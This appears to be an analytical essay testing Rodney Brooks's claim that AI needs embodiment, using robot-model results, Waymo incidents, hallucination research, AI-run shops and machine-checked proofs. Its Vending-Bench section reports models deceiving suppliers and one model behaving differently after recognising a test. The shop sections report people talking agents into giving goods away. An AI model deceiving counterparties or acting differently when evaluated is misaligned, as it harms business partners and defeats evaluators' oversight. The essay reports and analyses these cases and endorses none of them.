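A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the web. For example, Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, built π0.7 on Google's Gemma 3, an open language model with four billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called an action expert, to generate the movements.

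The model then learns from demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands. In the simplest version, training makes the recorded commands more probable by reducing this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, ℓ ; θ)

Here oₜ is the robot's sensor readings at time t, ℓ is the instruction, aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ are the next few commands, and θ is the network's parameters. This is a language model's loss with movements in place of words, and some systems turn movements into tokens. An action expert instead typically starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short, smooth sequence of commands. During operation, the network processes the camera images, sends a sequence of commands, and repeats, while a much faster control program makes the joints follow the commands.

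Demonstrations are too few to show a robot every kind of mug or every way of asking for one, so the language model supplies that knowledge. It can also divide a job into steps. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026, a separate reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps, passes them to the vision-language-action model and tries again if one fails (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This provides some of the planning that Brooks found missing, though it covers steps such as picking up a watering can, not adjustments of the grip.

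A Physical Intelligence robot succeeded in only 5% of its attempts at a task with an air fryer. After researchers spent about half an hour improving the wording of its instructions, it succeeded in 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*. The network could evidently make the movements already but needed better instructions to produce them. This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's 2023 comparison of a robot receiving GPT's words to a person hearing Klingon, because training on demonstrations had connected the words to images and movements. But a customer would not call a robot reliable if it failed 19 times out of 20 until someone found the right words.

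### Apps with legs and arms

In January 2026, Brooks restated his objection using his old distinction between situated and embodied machines. He wrote that current training for walking and dexterity ignores or tries to cancel out a robot's inertia and the forces on it, reducing the robot to "merely being situated". He called the results "just apps with legs and arms", and marked this as the most important sentence in the post.

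The commands that these networks produce help to explain what he means. They are usually target positions, not forces. A simple control program then acts like a spring between the target and the hand's actual position:

F = k · (x_target − x)

Suppose the stiffness k is 500 newtons per metre and the target is one centimetre below a table top. The hand stops at the surface and presses on it with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. If the robot misjudges the table's height by one centimetre, it will press twice as hard or not at all. That error hardly matters when handling a towel, but it could break a wine glass.

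The same formula shows that Brooks's charge is too strong for demonstrations by remote control. To make the robot press firmly while wiping a table, the operator steers its hand toward a target slightly below the table's surface, and the computer records both the target and the place where the hand stopped. The gap between them indicates the force, so a network can learn from it how hard to press. A video of a person wiping a table contains no targets, so the charge fits training on such videos much better.

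Brooks allows one exception, the suction gripper. Its cup changes shape to fit whatever it picks up, so the robot mainly has to choose the right spot and angle. Brooks thinks it may be possible to train such a gripper with purely visual data. He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles over the past eight years, while hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly.

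### What robots did in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large tests come from companies, which choose the tasks and have robots or software to sell. Their less flattering numbers are often the most informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how far robots running that 2025 model got through their tasks, on a scale where 1 is complete success:

| What was new | Progress score |
|---|---|
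| Nothing (familiar conditions) | 0.83 |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| Task | 0.70 |
| Movements | 0.54 |

A new appearance barely changed the score, but new movements cut it by about a third. One would expect this if the model learned to see and follow instructions from web data but learned to move only from robot data.

Gemini Robotics 2 can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. The success rate with this hand was 40% for sealing a ziplock bag and 36% for screwing in a light bulb, according to DeepMind figures reviewed by the software company eesel AI in *Gemini Robotics 2*. A simple two-fingered gripper on another robot made precise insertions 89.6% of the time. DeepMind says manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". The July scores may already be out of date, because DeepMind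 has since released a successor that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as an advance in dexterity and reliability.

The hand did worse at screwing the bulb in than at unscrewing it, which tolerates more error. To screw it in, the robot must keep the bulb aligned while turning it, and a person does this largely by feel. That fits Brooks's argument, but *Physical AI* (2026) describes other difficulties. A held object has no motor, so the fingers can move it only through contact, and to keep turning it they must release it, move and grip it again. Finger motors are also small and work close to their limits, so even with a better sense of touch, they may not deliver the force that the controller commands.

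Brooks also says that videos of robot hands show one task at a time, and that the skill doesn't generalise well beyond that task. Physical Intelligence has the best evidence against this. In 2025, the company reported that its model π0.5 could work in entirely new environments, though it called the model "far from perfect". The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so. The company is appropriately cautious about this result, calling it one of the "first signs" that its models can recombine skills.

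Holson has proposed a humanoid robot Olympics of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months after Brooks cited the list, Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, reporting that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. It fine-tuned its model to do this, so the result shows that robots can learn such tasks, but not that they can do them without fine-tuning. Brooks had already remarked that anyone could easily think of another 15 or 30 such tasks.

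Robots using these models have also started doing ordinary work. At a laundry, a robot running π0.6 worked without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, it would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In a warehouse, a robot running the same model packed 165 items an hour. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reported that success rates and speed rose with each new model, and that the people who intervene remotely were less tired. Such robots still need human help, as Brooks would expect, but one person could supervise several of them.

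### How much a run of successes proves

The longest runs without a failure come from GEN-1, a 2026 model made by the start-up Generalist AI. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports that GEN-1 stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded boxes more than 200 times without human intervention.

A robot that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a chance of pⁿ of n successes in a row, so we can ask how low p could be before such a run would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

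p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot succeeds in every trial, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 99.8% after 1,800 trials, or 98.5% after 200. After ten trials the figure is only 74%, so a robot with a perfect record might still fail one time in four. *Beyond Data Scaling*, an academic study from August 2026, calculated its success rates from ten trials each. A single robot arm averaged 92.5% on short, familiar tasks such as stacking cubes when its model had an extra stage of pre-training, and 77.5% when the model had skipped that stage. Averaging over several tasks makes the comparison more reliable than any single score, but the study is still small.

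The formula assumes that conditions stay the same. A run of 1,800 stackings is excellent evidence that the robot will stack the next block on the same bench, but almost no evidence that it can fold a shirt in someone's bedroom. According to The Robot Report, Generalist itself says that GEN-1 can't solve all tasks and that some would need a success rate above 99%. A robot that packed 165 items an hour with 99% accuracy would make a mistake about every 36 minutes.

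### Does more data keep helping?

Researchers who favour scaling can accept that today's robots are clumsy and expect more data to fix it. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that robot models obey scaling laws, as language models do, so they improve predictably with more data and computation. Such a law often has this form:

L(D) = L∞ + A · D^(−α)

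L is the prediction error, D is the amount of data, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the error starts at 1.0, L∞ is 0.2, and each tenfold increase in data halves the rest. The error falls to 0.6 with 10 times the data, 0.4 with 100 times and 0.3 with 1,000 times, but never below 0.2.

In these terms, Brooks claims that L∞ is high for data without touch. More video can't lower it, because the missing information isn't in any of the videos. A larger network won't help either, though *ScaleVLA* (2026) goes up to 552 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as π0.7. It is hard to tell where the error will level off while it is still falling steeply. A low average error can also hide the errors that matter, since a hand that is a few millimetres off does no harm in mid-air but may knock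 over the glass it is reaching for.

The most direct challenge to Brooks comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), which trains on the kind of data he rejects. The company pre-trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video, or about 170 years of waking life, and announced a scaling law based entirely on human data. Physical Intelligence has also found that larger-scale robot models start to benefit from videos of people.

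These results suggest that human video can help robots, but they don't show that it is enough for dexterity, which Brooks denies. A robot might learn from video where to reach and what to do next, and learn how hard to press from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence already improves its models with reinforcement learning on real tasks. This gives a robot feedback from its own movements, which Held's prism experiments suggested people need.

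### Putting touch into the data

Some academics are trying to record what the videos leave out. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about ten centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's, and touch sensors on the robot hand record contact. The wearer feels only resistance in the joints. Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulates the wearer's fingertips, but corrected this after checking with Agrawal.

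*PanTact* (2026) extends the idea to the whole body. People who carry several parcels often steady them with their elbows, hips or bellies. A robot that copies only a person's hand positions misses these contacts. Copying the person's joint angles doesn't solve the problem, because the robot's body has different proportions. PanTact's demonstrators therefore wear an interface that records contact with their bodies. The network learns to predict contacts as well as movements, and a controller tries to reproduce them with suitable parts of an ordinary humanoid.

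This research supports Brooks's diagnosis, but it also suggests that the existing method could work if touch were recorded and learned from like other data. A thousand people wearing such devices for 20 hours a week would produce a million hours of data in a year, which a company with billions of dollars could afford. Building good enough sensors may be harder. Brooks thinks that robots will need better sensors than any laboratory has built, and poor ones would limit what robots could learn even from a million hours of data.

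### Brooks's forecasts so far

Brooks has made several forecasts that this record can test.

| Forecast or statement | Made | Status in December 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No viable robotics application will make meaningful use of GPT-type models before 2030 | March 2023 | Close to failing | A profitable robot service that depends on a language model and seldom needs remote help |
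| Deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036 | March 2025 | Open, but on course | Robots at work that handle most everyday objects about as well as people do |
| No laboratory has shown a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps | Summer 2026 | Still standing | Repeated first visits to homes that outsiders choose |

The 2023 forecast was partly technical, since Brooks wrote that a GPT model attached to a robot is "only ungrounded symbols". That part has failed, because language models now help robots to fold laundry and pack orders. It is less clear whether the applications are viable. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models to their own machines. Later that month, Dina (2026) quoted the company in *Physical Intelligence in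 talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* as saying that real-world applications "are not easy". Brooks's forecast will probably still prove wrong, because the company's customers could make money before it does, and they have three more years.

Brooks's forecast about dexterity is safer, partly because "pathetic" is so vague. He allows that the dexterity of deployed robots may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Holson's list would make a fairer test if robots had to do the tasks in unfamiliar places, without special training for each. A 36% success rate on light bulbs is far short of that, although ten years is a long time in this field. Brooks also forecast in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, so by that forecast they could arrive before 2036.

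If robots become dexterous by 2032 with many touch sensors in their hands, Brooks's forecast will have been wrong, but his argument that they need touch data will still hold. To disprove that argument, a robot trained only on camera recordings would have to master a task that people do by feel, such as finding the keys at the bottom of a bag.

Brooks has also said that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, a prediction that is easier to check. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would start selling its Optimus robots to the public by the end of 2027, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A fleet that earned more than it cost by doing manual work would refute Brooks's prediction, but sales alone would not, since people may buy a robot that isn't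 very useful.

The statement about homes comes from Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In 2018 he named 2026 as the earliest year for a laboratory demonstration. A "no earlier than" forecast comes true if nothing happens, so it carries little risk in a slow field. He complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so he knows what obstacles robots usually meet there.

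The robots described above don't contradict Brooks. Those that ran π0.5 had wheels and could not climb steps. DeepMind's example of whole-body control is a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and walks a short distance to some shelves. Small four-legged robots can climb stairs, but Brooks doesn't count them as home robots because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful in a home. Excluding them is reasonable for a household helper, but it makes his statement narrower than it sounds. Getting over a step with a towel on it also depends mostly on balance, so a robot could pass this test and still be unable to screw in a light bulb.

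## Do failures in real use come from missing grounding?

A robot's errors compound over the steps of a task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time.

Now suppose that something catches and repairs a share c of the errors before they do any harm. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing the task is

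(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If p is 99% and c is 90%, this is again about 90%. Catching nine out of ten errors therefore helps as much as reducing the system's error rate to a tenth.

These calculations assume that errors occur at random, which is often wrong. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots fails on 1% of trips. If the failures are scattered over the year, staff occasionally have to rescue a robot. If the robots fail only on ice, and the city has three or four icy days a year, the average is the same but the whole fleet stops at once. In a colder city with 60 icy days, the same robots would fail on about 16% of trips. This increase is an effect of distribution shift, and it could not have been predicted from the 1% average alone. Testing may not reveal the problem either, since a test of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in 10,000 trips.

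Critics who blame a failure on missing grounding need a reason to think that a better connection to the world would have prevented it. Driverless taxis are a useful first case because they already have sensors and bodies.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars that sense the street with cameras, radar and lasers, and act on it directly. These cars are situated and embodied by Brooks's 1991 definitions.

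On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. These requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

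Brooks thinks the key phrase in this explanation is "request a confirmation check", which he takes to mean that people looked at the cars' camera images and told the cars what to do. He calls the check a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars, and he thinks the company had too few people to support it. His reading fits Waymo's account quite well. The company says it introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars and is now changing them to suit its current scale.

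The number of staff may not be the whole explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If staffing was similar in December and each of the 7,000 crossings had needed half a minute of an agent's time, 70 agents could have done all the work in 50 minutes. So either many requests arrived almost together, or they took much longer to answer. Many requests arriving together would be the icy-day problem. A short wait that does little harm when one car is at a dark light can block a whole district when hundreds of cars are waiting.

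Better grounding would probably not have prevented this failure. The cars could detect the dark traffic lights and had the right rule for crossing at them, but the procedure for handling uncertainty failed. Waymo's main technical remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts, which a car can't get by observing one traffic light more closely. This goes against Brooks's old advice to consult the world instead of a description of it, because the cars needed a description of the wider outage.

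Another of Brooks's stories is more like a failure of understanding. In November 2025, a delivery truck was parked facing uphill outside his house in San Francisco, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its tail lift. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it to hold it back. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round. The car eventually turned round, and he infers that a person had told it to. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a machine with good sensors can still lack a model of what the people in front of it are trying to do.

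### The freeway ban and the crash record

Waymo's cars have also had repeated trouble with roadworks. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June had told federal regulators about more than a dozen earlier entries into closed work zones.

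California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and saying that the company's earlier corrections had not stopped the problem. Driverless freeway rides can resume in the state only after Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

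The same company has an excellent crash record. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on similar streets, so its cars had 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes. The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

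Waymo chose the method, but an independent study supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement about which minor crashes people would report.

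The ban is consistent with the crash record. A car that blocks an intersection or drives into an empty work zone hasn't crashed, so neither incident affects the 82%. The human figures also exclude freeways, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how safely the cars drive there. The average over 271 million miles mostly reflects routine driving on ordinary streets, whereas regulators were worried about unusual situations.

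These cases are good evidence that embodiment is not sufficient for reliability. A car can have a body, excellent sensors and millions of miles of experience and still drive into a closed lane. Brooks, who has seen simpler machines fail in a similar way, told Newsweek that hospital delivery robots often end up switched off and pushed aside because they stop in corridors when they don't know what to do and block staff who are trying to save lives. But the taxis do not show that embodiment is unnecessary. Driving obviously requires sensors and contact with the road, and the taxis' crash record is consistent with that.

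### How much human help

The crash record reflects both the cars and the people who support them. In 2026, Brooks counted three groups who help the cars while they are working: customer agents who deal with passengers, remote staff who can direct a stuck car, and gig workers who do things like closing a door that a passenger left open, a job that pays about $20. Waymo describes a smaller role for the remote staff, saying that they do not drive or continuously watch the cars and that the software can reject their advice.

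Companies do not advertise how often people help driverless cars, but Brooks reports a belief that it happens every few miles. The true rate is probably lower, given Waymo's staffing. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so each of its 70 agents covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. At one request every three miles, each agent would get a new one every 32 seconds, which is possible if most requests take a few seconds. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators of driverless vehicles how often people intervene, and it describes the remote staff's role as "little-understood".

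Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators and, he writes, "just work". Those robots get human help too, because anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it. A pedestrian can't redirect a taxi that way, as Brooks found on his hill. His comparison shows that good design can make help immediate and easy to give, though this is much harder to arrange on a public road than in a warehouse.

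He also asks what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the helpers might have to look after themselves. This is his best point about the taxis, because people guard well against scattered errors but poorly against simultaneous ones. An earthquake would cause many errors at once and leave fewer people to deal with them. Waymo plans more training for the police and firefighters who deal with its cars, but they would be busy too.

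### Why language models invent facts

Language models don't see the street through cameras, so missing grounding is a more natural explanation for their mistakes. Brooks describes lawyers and judges who used them to write briefs and opinions and got invented precedents and citations. He blames such errors on training models to predict the next word.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. A network can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

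That explains why the model doesn't know, but it could still admit this. Kalai and colleagues argue that it guesses because of how developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose that a model has a probability p of being right and that a wrong answer costs k points. The average score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

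When the penalty k for a wrong answer is 0, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, but when k is 3, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions, because developers train models to do well on those tests.

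OpenAI compared two of its models, both now old, on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right slightly less often, at 22%, but it declined to answer 52% of the questions and was wrong on only 26%. Neither model had a body or could perceive the things it was asked about, yet GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors, so missing grounding can't explain how often a model guesses.

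The birthday example poses another problem for the embodiment critique, because a system could not use wheels and cameras to find out when a stranger was born. A person has to ask or look it up, and a language model with a search tool can look it up too. The search tool connects the model to the world through records that people keep. Brooks notes that Google's Gemini now links to real sources so that users can check its answers.

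Grounding in this weaker sense is part of the solution, because a model with access to court records could check whether a precedent exists. But access alone is not enough, because a model that has learned to guess may answer without checking. Kalai and colleagues' explanation works best for short questions with one right answer, and is less useful for explaining why a model misreads a correct document it was given.

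### Claude runs a shop

Running a business is a harder test, because mistakes accumulate and other people have interests of their own. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees talked the model into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

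The blazer mistake best fits the critics' explanation, since a system that could sense its own body, or the lack of one, would have had evidence against the claim. To avoid selling the cubes below cost, the model needed to check the cost and refuse the customer, and neither requires a body. The second trial supports this, because the shop improved without the model gaining a body. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable with newer models and better tools, although it still made legal mistakes and people could still manipulate it. Some of the new tools may have given the model better information, so the improvement is evidence that both access to facts and better training help.

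Resisting persuasion remained hard. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked another shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Developers train language models to be helpful, and people who want free goods can exploit that. The journalists were also trying to break the system, so the result does not show how it would cope with ordinary customers.

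Andon Labs runs a simulated version as well. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Every model starts with $500. The September 2026 results appear in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Compared with the starting money |
|---|---|---|
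| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times as much |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times as much |

All five models made a good profit over a long series of decisions, which is strong evidence against the idea that a model without a body must lose track of a long task. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, so progress was uneven. The three models that were new in September also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A business owner could not rely on any of them unsupervised. But missing grounding is a poor explanation for the deception, because people have bodies and cheat suppliers too, and the models had been told to make as much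 money as they could.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 did worse for a different reason. It recognised the simulation and even recalled details of the paper that described it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. The model was right that it was in a test, and the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it let this harm its trading.

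The opposite mistake, treating a real environment as simulated, did more damage in several 2026 cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models in these tests had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models had the evidence but gave it too little weight. Although telling a real environment from a simulated one sounds like what grounding should provide, more sensors might only have given these models more evidence to discount.

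A real shop is harder to run than a simulated one in ways the designers may not have thought of. Andon Labs also opened an AI-run store in San Francisco. A reporter who visited in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and the store was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The cause could be distribution shift, if the model learned what sells from places unlike that street. It could also be a bad location, or the shop may just be new, since many businesses run by people lose money at first.

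### Proofs and programs that a machine can check

In mathematics, language models did some of the most reliable work of 2026 without contact with the physical world. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

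If a model wrote 17 million lines with an average of only one error per million, its chance of making no errors would be about one in 24 million. Lean's checker keeps errors out of the proof by rejecting any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and the results already proved, and the model then tries something else. Even if only one attempt in a hundred were valid, the other 99 would use computing time but leave no mistake in the proof. In the earlier formula, c is practically 100%, so p hardly affects reliability.

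The same method works for some software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found in them. Such work used to take experts years. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

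A proof checker guarantees only the stated property. It would accept a perfect proof that a program does something its users don't want. Someone still has to decide which property to prove and express it correctly, for example by making sure that the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis is the one Riemann had in mind. This work requires relating symbols to what people care about, so grounding is still needed, but for a few statements that people can read rather than for millions of steps.

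Ma and Narayanan would probably call the checker a kind of grounding, since they count the rules of chess as enough to ground a chess program. It is not grounding in Harnad's sense, because Lean compares symbols only with other symbols. For mathematics, it is better to call the checker a substitute for grounding. It makes the output reliable in the way a pocket calculator is reliable, but this doesn't show whether the system understands anything about primes.

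Outside mathematics, a checker often needs its own connection to the world. A program that looks up legal citations works only because court clerks recorded real cases. A test of a robot's grip needs a sensor, and a test of a cake recipe needs someone to bake the cake. The critics are partly right about these tasks, because some part of the system has to be in contact with the world, though it need not be the language model.

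Waymo's confirmation requests were also a form of checking, but they worked badly in the power cut because the people answering them could handle only so many cars at a time. A good checker has to keep up when demand is highest and catch errors before they do harm. Lean meets both conditions, while a shop's bank balance meets neither, because the owner learns that money has gone without learning which decision lost it.

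### Brooks's prediction about boxes

Brooks predicts that from 2026 to 2035, language models will be useful when developers surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of which has yet to be invented. He adds that models that can explain which data led to their outputs will be the key to avoiding annoying, dangerous or stupid uses. He writes that boxing a model in improves it, but more training may not.

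The part of Brooks's prediction about surrounding mechanisms looks right so far. Lean, software tests, links to sources and the tools that helped Claude's shop make money all fit it. It is also a safe prediction, since almost all commercial software has safeguards. Brooks told Newsweek much the same about new technology in general, which he said is "embedded in a sea of other stuff". A language model that did important work reliably for years without any person or tool checking its output would be evidence against him.

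But Lean places almost no limit on what a model can try, so "boxed in" is a misleading description of the most successful case. Claude doesn't have to keep to approved theorems or familiar methods, and Lean accepted a proof that no human had managed to find. The modular design that Brooks recommended to Newsweek would have been much more restrictive. Strict checking of results can allow more freedom than strict control of actions, at least where mistakes along the way do no harm. A taxi doesn't have this freedom, because it can't undo driving into a work zone.

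His prediction about explanations has less support. A reader can trust a machine-checked proof without knowing which pages in the training data suggested a step. Links like Gemini's help readers check an answer, but they don't show that the linked document produced it. Explanations could still turn out to be as important as he thinks for legal or medical advice, where no automatic checker can settle every question.

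He is also too pessimistic about training. Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer reduces its errors even without external controls, as happened with OpenAI's two models. However, Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, which fits his warning that newer models are not always better. Neither part of the prediction depends on grounding. A developer who thought language models understood the world well would still want to check their work, just as engineers check one another's.

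### Slow deployment

In August 2026, Brooks gave another reason to expect change to come slowly. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Turning a new research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
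| Hype | Very fast (advertisements for AI agents filled San Francisco's buses in about a year) |
| Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more, even for software |
| Reshaping the world economy | More than 50 years of continuous large-scale use |

Brooks's software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991. Computer science students soon knew about Linux, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and first rode in one of Waymo's predecessors in 2012. He now uses Waymo in San Francisco, where the company has permission for about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny share of the city's cars.

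The argument about slow adoption is separate from the embodiment critique, although the same author makes both. Unix spread slowly because companies did not want to rebuild their systems around it, even though nobody doubted that it worked. If businesses are slow to adopt language models, that won't be evidence that the models lack a connection to the world.

Brooks also weakens his argument by choosing examples that took a long time. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that everyone makes this mistake about their own era. But chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within three years, because those people already had phones and had nothing to install or rebuild. His argument is stronger for companies that must reorganise their work, and for anything that needs vehicles, depots and staff.

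His remark that making something work at scale is far harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers is relevant to reliability. Waymo's confirmation checks had coped with smaller power cuts but failed when the fleet and the power cut were both large. Growth is itself a distribution shift that brings rare conditions more often and can overwhelm a safeguard that worked for a few cars.

### The cases compared

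| Case | Would better grounding have helped? | Main rival cause | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis stuck in the power cut | Probably not, since the cars could detect dark lights and had the right rule | Requests for human confirmation arrived faster than people answered them | The rival cause |
| Taxi trying to pass the delivery truck | Not by adding a body, though a better view of the load might have | A poor model of what people were about to do | The rival cause, from one anecdote |
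| Taxis entering closed freeway lanes | Unclear, because Waymo has not fully explained the cause | Rare and varied road conditions | Still open, but a missing body is ruled out |
| Invented facts | Yes, in the form of access to records | Scoring that rewards guessing | Both, with scoring the better explanation of why models don't admit ignorance |
| Claude's claim to be wearing a blazer | Possibly, through information about its own lack of a body | Imitation of human writers | Neither clearly |
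| Selling goods at a loss or giving them away | Only through better information about costs | Training to be helpful, and customers who exploit it | Mostly the rival cause |
| Deceiving suppliers in the simulated shop | No | A goal of making as much money as possible | The rival cause |
| Fable 5.2's timid trading | No, since it had correctly recognised the simulation | Poor judgement about how to act in a test | The rival cause |
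| Success of machine-checked proofs and programs | Needed only to state the right theorem or property | A checker that tests every step | The checker |
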